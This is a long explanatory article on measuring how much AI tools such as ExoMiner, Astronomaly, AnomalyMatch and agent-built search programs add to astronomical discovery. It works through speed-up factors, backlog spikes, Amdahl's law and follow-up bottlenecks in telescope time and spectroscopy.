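The discovery rate rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. New data alone would have raised it eightfold, to 800, and AI multiplies that by 1.25. This 1.25 is the speed-up factor, the discovery rate with AI tools divided by the rate the same field would have had without them. Someone who compared only the first and last years would put AI's effect at 10, which is eight times too high.

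Astronomers can observe the 800 directly only by running the older software on the new data. A yield simulation can estimate it in advance if the simulation uses the older software's chance of detection. For example, Gaia has finished observing, and the forecast rise from 7,500 planets in its fourth release to 120,000 in its fifth assumes the same standard of evidence in both. If astronomers use AI to search the fifth release and find 120,000 planets, this forecast gives no reason to credit AI with any of the increase.

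Software can still make a large difference, with or without AI. *A generative model for Gaia astrometric orbit catalogs* (2024) estimates that if the Gaia team processed the fourth release in the same way as the third, it would find planets only within about 160 light-years, even those of ten Jupiter masses. Changing which orbits the team fits and which results it throws away could double this distance for the smallest stars and more than quadruple it for stars like the Sun. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that could mean between eight and 64 times as many stars to search. A fair baseline for AI would have to include ordinary improvements like this one.

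Counting candidates won't show how much AI contributes to finding planets. *Searching for substellar companion candidates with Gaia* (2025) used statistics on how irregularly stars moved to list 9,698 stars in Gaia's third release that may have planets. In *ExoDNN* (Cowing, 2026), a neural network produced 7,414 candidates from the same release. The AI list is shorter, but the two searches covered different samples of stars, and neither count shows how many candidates are real planets. Both counts are hundreds of times larger than the 17 candidates of planetary mass from the search that fitted orbits.

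A modest gain from AI is also hard to detect by comparing a result with a forecast. In Lammers and Winn's model, the number of planets found around brighter stars grows with the inverse cube of the detection threshold. If an AI tool could reliably detect wobbles 10% smaller than before, it would find about 37% more planets (1 / 0.9³ = 1.37). That would be valuable, but the forecast for the fourth release has an error of 28%, so a result 37% above it could easily mean that giant planets are more common than astronomers thought. To tell which explanation is right, somebody has to run the AI tool and the older program on the same data.

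## Measure what AI adds to the search

Researchers rarely rerun the older method on the same data after a machine search, but many papers report enough to estimate what AI added. How much it added depends partly on whether the software sorts signals into known classes or ranks objects by how odd they look.

### How a classifier works

TESS's standard software picks out stars that dim at regular intervals. Many of these dimming signals come from two stars eclipsing each other, from a neighbouring star or from the instrument itself. ExoMiner++, a neural network from NASA's Ames Research Center, then sorts the signals caused by planets from the rest.

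*ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025) bases its network on how experts check a signal. The software folds the star's brightness record at the period of the signal, so that the dips line up. Separate branches of the network then handle separate clues. If every other dip is deeper, the signal probably comes from a pair of unequal stars. A faint extra dip between the main ones also suggests a stellar companion, although a large, hot planet can cause one too. Images taken during and outside the dips help show whether the target star or a neighbour dimmed. The last layers combine the clues into a score between 0 and 1.

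Training adjusts all the branches together until the scores match how astronomers have already classified the same signals. The network can therefore find a planet that people overlooked, but it can classify a signal only as a planet or a false alarm.

The user chooses the score above which a signal counts as a candidate, and a higher threshold raises purity but lowers completeness. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network finds about 80% of the planets when its threshold gives 95% purity. In a list of 1,000 signals, 56 of them from planets, it would flag 47 signals, two of them false, and miss 11 planets.

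Those figures hold only if planets cause 5.6% of the signals, as they do in the labelled data. If planets caused only 1% of the signals in unexplored data, the network would find eight of the ten planets in 1,000 signals, but at the same error rate it would also let through two or three false alarms. Purity would drop from 95% to about 76%. Unlabelled signals probably contain a smaller share of planets, because people tend to identify the clear cases first, so a forecaster who applies the test-set purity to them will usually expect too many real planets.

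Harder data also reduce completeness. TESS's full-frame images cover far more stars than the preselected list it observes most often, but each pixel is 21 arcseconds across, so light from several stars often mixes. Martinho and colleagues gave a new version of the network a map of the neighbouring stars and their brightness. It caught 94% of the false alarms from nearby stars, up from 92%, but gave lower scores to real planets. At 95% purity, the new version found 77% of the planets among the preselected stars and 65% of those in the full-frame images.

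### Anomaly detectors and the expert in the loop

An anomaly detector ranks objects by how unusual they are. One of the best-known is Astronomaly, which the South African astronomer Michelle Lochner develops with colleagues and describes in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026). The software first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, called features, such as the dimensions of ellipses that trace a galaxy's outline. An algorithm then looks for objects whose features differ from the rest. One common choice, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random. An outlier ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical galaxy.

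A scratch on an image is also an outlier, so Astronomaly uses active learning, in which a person labels a small number of well-chosen examples and the program learns from them. An astronomer scores the objects at the top of the ranking for how interesting they are. The program uses the scores to rank everything again, moving objects that resemble the interesting ones up and the artefacts down. The astronomer then scores the new top of the list, and the cycle repeats. A few ratings can change the order of millions of images.

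The choice of features limits which anomalies a search can find. Ellipses describe shape, so a galaxy with an ordinary shape and a bizarre colour would get a low rank. Neural networks can learn richer features from the data, but odd galaxies then form neat groups deep among the ordinary ones instead of at the edges, where an outlier search would find them. Lochner also describes a network that learned to predict the next brightness measurement of a changing source, so that a wrong prediction would flag an anomaly. The network was so flexible that it could fit almost anything, so few sources stood out.

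Lochner's newer version, Astronomaly: Protégé, learns directly from the user's ratings what they find interesting, instead of measuring strangeness. That is sensible for building samples of rare objects. It is less clear whether it helps find unexpected ones, since the user's existing interests steer the search. Lochner thinks it can still learn a more general sense of "interesting" and recommend sources the user would not have considered.

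AnomalyMatch, a program from the European Space Agency, learns from a handful of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled images (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, *AnomalyMatch*, 2025). To learn from an unlabelled image, the program flips or crops it slightly and has its network classify the result. If the network's confidence is above a threshold such as 95%, the program treats the answer as correct and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted version of the image. An expert then marks the top-scoring images as anomalous or ordinary, and training resumes.

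Gómez and colleagues compared AnomalyMatch with Astronomaly on about 65,000 galaxies that volunteers had classified. The two did about equally well overall, with Astronomaly ahead at the very top of the ranking and AnomalyMatch ahead further down. AnomalyMatch's top 2,000 images included 662 galaxies that at least 80% of volunteers had called odd, or one in three, compared with about one in thirty in a random sample. An expert using the ranking would therefore find odd galaxies roughly ten times as fast, but one who stopped at 2,000 images would miss two-thirds of them.

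### A hundred million Hubble images

The largest of these searches covered the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used AnomalyMatch to score small images of 99.6 million sources. Training took less than four hours and scoring two and a half days. A person looking at one image a second, without a break, would need more than three years.

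They then inspected the 5,000 images with the highest scores. Removing duplicate images of the same object left 1,339 objects, which O'Ryan classified using their appearance and the literature. The objects included 629 merging or interacting galaxies, 35 "jellyfish" galaxies that trail long streams of gas, and 140 candidate gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc. Confirming the lenses will require modeling or further observation. Another 163 objects were ordinary, so the purity was about 88%. The completeness is unknown because nobody knows how many anomalies lie below the top 5,000.

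The search also drifted far from its original purpose. O'Ryan and Gómez began with three images of edge-on protoplanetary disks, the disks of gas and dust around young stars, and hoped to find more. The network also gave high scores to other strange shapes, and they added the best of these to the training set. By the end, the training set contained 375 anomalies, of which 178 were mergers. The finished network found many mergers but no new protoplanetary disks. One reason may be that astronomers have rarely observed such disks through the filter used for the archive's images.

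### Planet signals from Kepler and TESS

In the first ExoMiner search, the original network statistically validated 301 new planets among 1,922 Kepler objects that still needed follow-up analysis (*ExoMiner*, 2021).

ExoMiner++ classified 7,330 of 147,568 unlabelled TESS signals as planet candidates. NASA announced this as 7,000 targets, but there are fewer distinct candidates than signals, because TESS often observes the same star several times and each observation can produce another signal. According to Valizadegan and colleagues, the 7,330 signals correspond to 1,868 candidates already on the official TESS list, 69 on a list maintained by the wider community, and 50 new ones.

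The 2026 version scored about 150,000 further signals, this time from full-frame images. It scored 2,831 of them above 0.5 and 447 above 0.95, but none above 0.99. Some of these belong to known planets that the matching procedure missed. Only 58 of the signals above 0.5 suggest a planet smaller than 1.7 times Earth's radius, and most have periods shorter than the 27 days TESS usually observes a patch of sky.

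### General models as classifiers and search agents

The networks described so far each do one job and need training for it, but a general language model can often start from written instructions. In the experiment by Stoppa and colleagues, Gemini reached its 93% average accuracy with 15 examples per survey, whereas conventional image classifiers can need hundreds of thousands.

On one of the three surveys, cutting the examples from 15 to six lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but cutting them to three lowered it by 6.9 points. Stoppa and colleagues also had Gemini rate its own explanations, then added a few of the low-rated cases to the examples. Accuracy on that survey rose from 93.4% to 96.7%, which halved the number of errors. The gain might be smaller on new data, because the extra examples came from the survey used for the test. Gemini's main advantage is in the weeks or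 months before a new telescope has enough labelled images to train a specialised network.

Language models can also build and run the search. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, posted on 24 November 2026, describes two amateur astronomers who looked for planets in public data. The details here come from *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, used its coding agent Codex to compare published search methods and combine them into one program. Codex then repeatedly tested and revised the program. In the finished version, one agent scans for suspicious dips and another examines them more closely. Bond ran it on about 100,000 stars from Kepler and got more than 200 signals, ten of them from known planets. He sent his results to an astronomer at the SETI Institute, whose independent search found the same two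 signals Bond had singled out. One of them, if real, comes from a planet about 2.4 times as wide as Earth that orbits its star every 13.8 days.

Ethan Byrd, the founder of an email start-up, used OpenAI's Astra model to review the methods, write the software and run the first checks. He searched data on about 19 million stars from TESS and other archives and found 49 candidates. He has submitted the strongest to the TESS team. Nobody has confirmed any of the new candidates from either search, and confirmation could take months or years.

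Byrd has one candidate for every 390,000 stars, while the 2022 simulation of TESS's yield predicted roughly one detectable planet for every 750 stars over seven years. The two samples of stars differ, but the gap is so wide that this first pass must have been either very strict or very incomplete. Bond's program found ten known planets, which shows that it works, but measuring its completeness would also require the number of known planets around the same stars that it missed.

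Both amateurs used existing ways to detect planets. Their agents read the professional literature, turned it into working code and ran it, which used to take a specialist. An astronomer at the SETI Institute thinks such amateurs could help explore the many Kepler stars outside the telescope's original target list. If nobody would otherwise have searched those stars, the old rate was zero and a speed-up factor is meaningless, so the gain has to be stated in planets per year.

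| Search | Data searched | Flagged | Not previously known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExoMiner, 2021 | 1,922 Kepler objects needing more analysis | hundreds | 301 | Validated planets |
| ExoMiner++, 2025 | 147,568 TESS signals | 7,330 signals from 1,987 objects | 50 | Candidates |
| ExoMiner++ 2.0, 2026 | About 150,000 TESS signals | 2,831 signals | Mixed with known objects | Candidates |
| AnomalyMatch, 2025 | 99.6 million Hubble images | 1,339 objects in the top 5,000 images | About 750 | Classified by eye |
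| Bond with Codex, 2026 | About 100,000 Kepler stars | More than 200 signals | 2 singled out | Candidates, found again independently |
| Byrd with Astra, 2026 | About 19 million stars | 49 | 49 | Candidates, one submitted to the TESS team |

### Estimate the speed-up factor

For a search of a fixed set of data, the calculation is short:

speed-up factor ≈ (A + B) / A

A is the number of objects the previous method found in those data, including any the AI search also found, and B is the number only the AI search found. All the objects have to meet the same standard of evidence, and ideally both methods get the same amount of expert time.

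For ExoMiner++, B is 50. The official list held 2,506 TESS objects labelled as planet candidates, so the factor is at most about 2,556 / 2,506, or 1.02. A reader of the press release, which mentions 7,000 targets, would have expected a far larger factor. The comparison slightly understates the network's ability, because astronomers had already examined many of these signals and it could add only what they had missed.

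The larger benefit of ExoMiner++ may come from the candidates it rejects. It accepted only 1,797 of those 2,506. If the other 709 are all false and telescope time stays the same, astronomers who skip them will confirm about 1.4 times as many planets per night. If some of the 709 are real, the gain is smaller, and astronomers may not look at those planets for a long time.

The Hubble search found about 750 objects that are both unusual and new, going by O'Ryan and Gómez's breakdown by class. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, although O'Ryan and Gómez judged 163 of the 1,339 objects to be ordinary. They count 810 objects with no entry in the literature, but that number includes some of the ordinary ones.

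A should include every known lens, even those AnomalyMatch missed. AnomalyMatch found 140 candidate lenses, 54 of them already in the literature. Dividing 140 by 54 gives a factor of 2.6, but this counts only the known lenses that AnomalyMatch found. Gómez and colleagues cite an earlier search of the Hubble archive, from 2022, that identified 252 candidate lenses. With 252 as A and the 86 new ones as B, the factor is 1.3. This is rough, because the two searches did not use exactly the same images, but it is much closer to what the formula is meant to measure.

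Processing speed is a poor substitute for either number. The computer went through the 99.6 million Hubble images about 460 times as fast as a person looking at one a second without sleep. But nobody was going to look at them all. The realistic alternative was a more selective search, which would have found some of the same objects.

Researchers can learn what both methods miss by hiding artificial objects in the data and counting how many are found. White (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested an autonomous analysis system of the same name, unrelated to OpenAI's model, in this way. The system's outlier detector recovered the right fraction of planted anomalies in ten sealed sets of simulated galaxies, with purity above 99%. However, real anomalies may be odd in ways the test's designer didn't think of.

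Finally, the factor by which AI increases the number of candidates does not also apply to confirmed objects. In May 2026, the T16 Project announced 11,554 planet candidates, 10,061 of them new (Bad Astronomy, *Astronomers find over ten thousand potential new exoplanets*, 2026). Astronomers knew of nearly 6,300 confirmed planets at the time and 6,445 five months later.

### A spike and a lasting rise

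The temporary rise from clearing a backlog can be far larger than the lasting one. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 findable objects, new observations add 500 a year, and people find 200 a year. The backlog is growing by 300 a year. Then somebody builds a program that finds everything within a year. With B for the backlog, I for the yearly inflow and H for the number that people find per year,

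first-year multiple = (B + I) / H = 10,500 / 200 = 52.5

lasting multiple = I / H = 500 / 200 = 2.5

In the second year the number of discoveries falls by 95%, although the program works as well as before. The rate cannot go back up unless the telescope collects more data or a better method finds fainter objects.

An average over several years mixes the two effects, and the result depends on how many years it covers.

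| Years since the search began | Total found with the program | Total people would have found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 200 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 400 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 |

The multiple averages 7.5 over the ten years, but it is 52.5 in one year and 2.5 in each of the other nine.

The spike is harder to recognise when it is spread over several years. If experts can check only 2,500 of the program's finds a year, the backlog shrinks by 2,000 a year and lasts five years. During that time the field makes discoveries at 12.5 times the old rate, and anyone fitting a curve to the data would see a stable new level. Once the backlog is gone, the rate drops to 2.5 times the old one.

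Real searches also miss objects. A program with 60% completeness would find 6,300 objects in the first year, 31.5 times the old rate, and 300 a year after that, 1.5 times the old rate. If a program with 90% completeness searched the same data after five years, it would find another 3,750. Several such improvements in a row could look like steady growth even though the archive was running out of objects to find.

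The Hubble search allows a rough estimate of the lasting rate of discovery. The camera that took the images went into service in 2002, so the 750 or so new anomalies built up over about 20 years. If they built up evenly, running the same search on each year's new images would add fewer than 40 a year. Kepler no longer collects data, so its inflow is zero, and ExoMiner's 301 planets all came from the backlog.

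The cleanest way to measure the lasting effect is to run the program on only the latest year of observations and compare what it finds with what people found in the same observations. Surveys that run both automated and human searches could make this comparison routinely.

### Has a machine search found a new kind of phenomenon?

There is one good candidate, a radio source that Astronomaly picked out of a survey of galaxy clusters by MeerKAT, a radio telescope in South Africa. Lochner and colleagues reported it in 2023 and named it SAURON, for "steep and uneven ring of non-thermal radiation". Lochner writes that it resembles no known source and that nobody has established its physics. It could be what remains after two supermassive black holes merged.

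SAURON is a single object, and it may be a strange example of a familiar kind that looks new only because nobody has explained it yet. It would not qualify for Harwit's list, which required a prominent place in textbooks. The discovery also depended partly on MeerKAT, whose survey supplied the data. It is hard to know whether a person browsing the same images would have noticed the ring, though Schisler and Bell both noticed pulsars without AI.

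In the Hubble search, AnomalyMatch gave a high score early in training to a lensed quasar, a bright galactic nucleus that appears as several points of light around a nearer galaxy. Astronomers know of fewer than 200 such systems, and the training set contained none. O'Ryan and Gómez added this one to the training set, and the program found four more. All five were already in the literature, so none was a new discovery. But the program had flagged the first without any examples of lensed quasars, so if the class had been unknown, an expert would at least have seen one near the top of the list.

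The same search found 43 objects that O'Ryan could not classify, none of them in the literature. These could include a new kind of object, but he and Gómez think that many could be jellyfish galaxies outside the clusters where these normally occur. They think that others may not be galaxies at all, and so are outside their expertise. Specialists in other areas might recognise some of them at once.

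White sets a stricter standard, under which a discovery has to make an expert in the field say, "I did not know that, and here is the evidence." Before crediting an autonomous system with a discovery, White would want its operators to run it on data whose patterns they don't know, and to register its predictions and specify the follow-up observations in advance. None of the searches described here met all three conditions, and White claims no discovery for ASTRA.

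One of White's experiments also suggests that language-model agents might overlook a new phenomenon because they accept what they are told to expect and might explain away measurements that don't fit. White gave agents a task about filaments of interstellar gas, along with a wrong reference value for when a filament is in balance. The agents fitted the data well but adopted the wrong value in all six runs.

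However, the short list of successes is weak evidence that machines can't discover new kinds of phenomena, because such discoveries are rare. At Harwit's post-war rate of 0.56 a year, all of astronomy would have produced between three and four since 2020, when Astronomaly's first results on variable stars appeared. Deep learning features in about 5% of astronomy papers. If it produced discoveries in proportion to that share, the expected number by now would be about 0.2, so it would be unsurprising if there were no confirmed cases.

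## Find the slowest stage

The T16 Project's search flagged about ten thousand new planet candidates, but astronomers still have to check them, which takes people and telescope time. Every discovery passes through several stages, and the other stages limit how much is gained by speeding up one. The gain also depends on whether a forecaster is predicting how soon one project will finish or how many discoveries a field will make in a year.

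### How much sooner one project finishes

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 40 spent on analysis and 60 on getting telescope time, observing and publishing. Each step has to wait for the one before it. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the analysis takes four weeks and the whole project takes 64, so the project finishes 1.56 times as fast.

The general formula is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

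speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that the improved step used to take, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. However large s gets, the speed-up for the whole project stays below 1 / (1 − p). If p is 40%, that limit is 1.67, so even instant analysis would speed up the project only slightly more than analysis that is ten times faster.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
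|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses the case in the top row to argue against optimistic forecasts. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Slow steps remain, such as peer review, where revisions can take years.

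Estimating p is hard because it is a share of calendar time, not working hours. If a team analyses old data for three months while it waits six months for new observations, faster analysis won't finish the project any sooner. The forecast also has to include time spent checking the AI's work. If checking uses a quarter of the 36 weeks saved in the example, the project takes 73 weeks and the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.37.

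Amdahl's law also assumes that the project keeps the same steps, so it works better for tools that speed up existing steps than for tools that change the plan. The formula doesn't account for the time saved if AI removes a step altogether or stops a team from spending two years on an idea that wouldn't have worked.

### How much a whole field can produce

Teams in a field work on different objects at the same time, so while one waits for a spectrum, others are searching, observing and publishing. The length of each project therefore matters less than how many objects each stage can handle in a year, and the stage with the least capacity limits the field's output.

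Suppose a search flags 10,000 candidates a year, of which 30% are real, and astronomers have 600 follow-up slots, each long enough to settle one candidate. If they choose targets at random, they confirm

600 × 0.30 = 180 objects a year

The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time, and then when two do.

| Change | Follow-up slots | Purity of the targets | Confirmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
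| None | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Ten times as many candidates | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Better sorting | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Perfect sorting | 600 | 100% | 600 |
| A second telescope | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |
| A second telescope and better sorting | 1,200 | 90% | 1,080 |

Better sorting triples the output without a new telescope, a larger gain than doubling the telescope time would give. But the field can make this gain only once. Raising purity from 90% to 100% adds just 60 objects, and after that only more follow-up increases the output.

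The starting purity of 30% is realistic. *Astronomical Discovery* reports that Joshua Roth, who worked on the T16 Project's search, expects only 3,000 to 5,000 of its roughly 10,000 new candidates to be real planets. That is a purity of 30% to 50%, but it is an estimate, and nobody has measured the purity yet.

Better searches can also reduce the number of slots, because they tend to find fainter objects, which take longer to check. When sky glow is the main source of noise, an object half as bright needs four times the exposure. If all the new targets were half as bright as the old ones, 600 slots would become 150. Even at 90% purity, astronomers would then confirm only 135 objects a year, fewer than before the sorting improved.

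The limiting stage is usually the one with a queue in front of it. A forecaster can check this by asking whether doubling that stage's capacity would raise the final count.

### Spectra for a million supernovae

For supernovae and other transients (objects that appear or change over a short time), the slowest stage is getting spectra. *The DESI Transients Survey* (Hall, Palmese and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 12% of the transients on the Transient Name Server have a classification. That share will probably fall. Astronomers expect Rubin Observatory to discover about a million supernovae a year, and *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics* (2026) predicts spectra for only a few percent of the objects Rubin finds, even with telescopes dedicated to the task. The number of spectra need not fall, though, since 3% of a million is 30,000 a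 year.

Spectra are scarce because a spectrum requires a much longer exposure than a picture, and most spectrographs can observe only one object at a time (*MALLORN*, 2025).

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona gets around the second problem with 5,000 optical fibres, which robots point at separate objects. It observes more than 100,000 objects a night, and sometimes one happens to contain a supernova. Hall and colleagues searched the archive for these chance observations and also began placing spare fibres on known transients. They have classified more than 250, some of them about 40 times fainter than the Bright Transient Survey's limit, with almost no effect on DESI's main work. Once Rubin's survey is running, they expect to classify around 1,000 a year. That is a valuable addition, but only a thousandth of the supernovae Rubin is expected to find, and the extra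 capacity comes more from fibres and robots than from AI.

The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), from a workshop on fast-changing events in the sky, calls spectroscopy a critical bottleneck that will get much worse over the next decade. It expects two planned space telescopes, UVEX and Lazuli, to relieve the bottleneck only partly.

A missed supernova is also harder to recover than a missed planet. The explosion fades within weeks or months, so astronomers who can't get telescope time before then lose the chance to take its spectrum. They can still measure its distance later by observing its host galaxy. A planet candidate keeps passing in front of its star, so astronomers can check it years later.

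### The queue for planets and telescopes

Planet candidates can still be confirmed long after they are found, so a backlog builds up. When the number of confirmed planets reached 6,000 in September 2025, more than 8,000 candidates from all missions were awaiting confirmation, according to IPAC's *The NASA Exoplanet Archive Hits 6,000 Planets*.

Astronomers have confirmed just over 1,000 TESS planets in about eight years, or roughly 125 a year. At that pace, confirming the 4,835 remaining candidates would take almost 40 years. Even at 420 a year, the recent rate for all telescopes and methods combined, it would take more than 11. Adding the T16 Project's candidates would roughly triple the list. Many of these candidates are false signals, and astronomers may never check others because their stars are so faint.

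The most powerful telescopes have the longest queues. For the observing year that began in July 2025, astronomers requested about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope, around nine times what was available. If AI helped them write twice as many proposals, the telescope would still observe for the same number of hours. The selection committee might find better proposals in the longer list, but it would also have twice as much to read. The University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026) notes that astronomers can wait months for time on a large ground-based telescope, and may have to wait months more if the data are poor.

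### Waits set by nature

Some steps take a long time however much equipment astronomers have. Jupiter takes almost 12 years to orbit the Sun. To find a planet like it from the motion of its star, astronomers usually have to watch the star for most of an orbit. Planets similar to Jupiter and Saturn are now appearing in the catalogue largely because surveys have run long enough to detect them, according to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's notes published on the news site Astrobiology.

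Suppose astronomers watch a star for 12 years and then spend two years on analysis and publication. If AI makes the analysis and publication ten times faster, the project takes 12.2 years instead of 14, a speed-up of about 1.15 times.

For the field as a whole, the wait causes a delay but doesn't by itself limit the number of planets, because astronomers can watch many stars at once:

stars completed per year = stars being watched / years needed for each

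A programme that watches 1,200 stars for 12 years each, with starting dates spread evenly, finishes 100 stars a year. Doubling the number of stars would eventually double that rate, but observations of the new stars would not cover a full 12-year orbit until the end of 2038. The number of planets with 12-year orbits found in the next decade therefore depends mostly on which stars astronomers are already watching. Software can help somewhat by combining old measurements from several telescopes into a longer record, or by identifying unpromising stars early so that astronomers can replace them.

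The same reasoning applies to finding planets by their transits. A planet with a one-year orbit dims its star once a year, so seeing three transits takes at least two years, whatever classifier astronomers use.

### A survey of 637 scientists

Other sciences seem to have similar bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines an analysis of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

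Saving seven hours a week implies a fairly small gain. If a scientist can do 40 hours of work in 33, weekly output rises by a factor of 1.21, assuming nothing else limits it. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a news article by Peter Hall, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the savings on checking AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, losing a quarter of them reduces the factor to 1.15.

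In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter said that physical experiments or data collection held them up, and in the physical sciences and engineering it was closer to a third. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

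A growing backlog means that scientists are getting ideas faster than they can test them. They may still be testing more than before, but the survey doesn't measure how much more. Codreanu also told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If they are, a longer list lets a laboratory choose better experiments, much as better sorting lets a telescope observe better targets, and Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with that choice. If most of the extra ideas are poor, the longer list mainly adds work.

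The survey has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Peter Hall points out. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, and people sometimes misjudge how long a task would have taken without a tool.

Records of what scientists do with AI avoid the second problem and suggest that much of this use falls outside the slow stages. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions with its Claude models, researchers used AI mainly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for collecting data and generating ideas, although these ranked as the most important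 tasks in a related survey, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of scientists said they expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that AI completes research tasks faster. By Amdahl's law, that is a good reason only if those tasks take up a large share of a project's time.

This share varies greatly between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, so in mathematics AI can speed up nearly every step. A prediction about what a protein does still needs a test in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Peter Hall that robots can so far automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Astronomy lies in between, because searching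 stored data is entirely digital but taking a spectrum requires a telescope and a clear night.

### Confirming planets by calculation

So far these calculations treat the amount of follow-up per discovery as fixed, but AI may reduce it. The best-established example is statistical validation, in which astronomers commonly accept a planet if the calculated chance of a false alarm is below 1%. They then don't have to measure the planet's mass, which can take many nights. Astronomers used this method to validate the 1,284 planets announced together in 2016 and the 301 that ExoMiner added.

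Validation still uses some telescope time. Astronomers widely use high-resolution images to rule out false alarms from sources such as neighbouring stars (*Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation*, summary republished by Cowing, 2026). Some signals remain uncertain even after careful work. Astronomers recently validated three rocky planets around TOI-789, a small red star about 140 light-years away, but a fourth signal from the star is still only a candidate (Cowing, *Characterization of the Compact Multi-planet System TOI-789*).

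The method is weaker for giant planets because brown dwarfs and the smallest stars are about as large as Jupiter, and a transit shows an object's size but not its mass. Most of the T16 Project's candidates are probably giant planets close to their stars, according to *Astronomical Discovery*, so many of them will need mass measurements. Validation may therefore not clear this backlog as quickly as it cleared Kepler's in 2016.

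### Classifying supernovae without spectra

Astronomers can also classify a supernova from changes in its brightness and colour, using only the images that the survey takes anyway. According to *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, Rubin's survey should produce 400,000 type Ia supernovae that astronomers can classify this way and use to measure cosmic distances. No spectrograph could observe them as quickly as the survey finds them.

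These classifications are less certain. Different kinds of transient can brighten and fade in similar ways (*AppleCiDEr. II. SpectraNet*, 2025). Hall and colleagues say that about 40% of the transients on the Transient Name Server have no public brightness measurements. As with searches for outliers, researchers have developed this software largely on simulated data, according to Rehemtulla and colleagues.

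Errors matter most for rare objects, such as tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart. Astronomers have found only about 240 of these events, but *MALLORN* cites a prediction that Rubin will detect a few thousand a year. If there were 3,000 among a million supernovae, a classifier that found 80% of them but mistook 1% of the supernovae for them would list 2,400 real events and 10,000 false ones. That would be ten times as many real events as astronomers have ever found, but astronomers would need spectra to tell which ones were real. Classification without spectra can therefore help a lot with common types, because astronomers can study them statistically and correct for a known error rate, but it can also increase the demand for spectra of rare ones.

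A transient's distance and apparent brightness together give its true brightness, which rules out some kinds of explosion. *DETECT* (2026) describes a program that checks every hour whether newly reported transients lie in galaxies whose distance DESI has already measured. The program's developers intend it for choosing which transients to follow up and say that it doesn't replace a spectrum.

In *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy*, Bom, Mahabal and colleagues (2026) think astronomers should worry less about accurate labels and more about which observation would teach them the most. Suppose software gives a day-old transient a 60% chance of being a type Ia supernova. An astronomer can't decide from that probability alone whether to take a spectrum tonight. Waiting does little harm if the transient is an ordinary type Ia, but if it is a rare explosion, astronomers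 will lose the chance to measure its early colours. Bom and colleagues propose AI agents that would compare possible observations and recommend one, within limits that people set.

They propose this but report no trial of it. It would also complicate the capacity calculation. Using a telescope's slots for strange, uncertain signals might confirm fewer objects than using them for safe targets, even if it revealed more new kinds of phenomena.

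### An AI schedule for the Blanco telescope

AI could also get more observations out of each night. Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, trained a neural network on 553 nights of the Dark Energy Survey, which used the four-metre Blanco telescope in Chile. The network learned to predict the survey's next patch of sky and colour filter from information such as the Moon's position, the sharpness of recent images and the survey's progress. On 24 June 2026, the network controlled the telescope for 5.2 hours and took 149 exposures.

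Hur and colleagues judged each exposure by how much it was worth compared with one of the same length in standard conditions:

t_eff = η² × (0.9 / w)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, w is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds, b is the sky's brightness, and b_dark is the brightness of a standard dark sky. The exposures that night averaged 0.75, the same as in a simulation of the same night.

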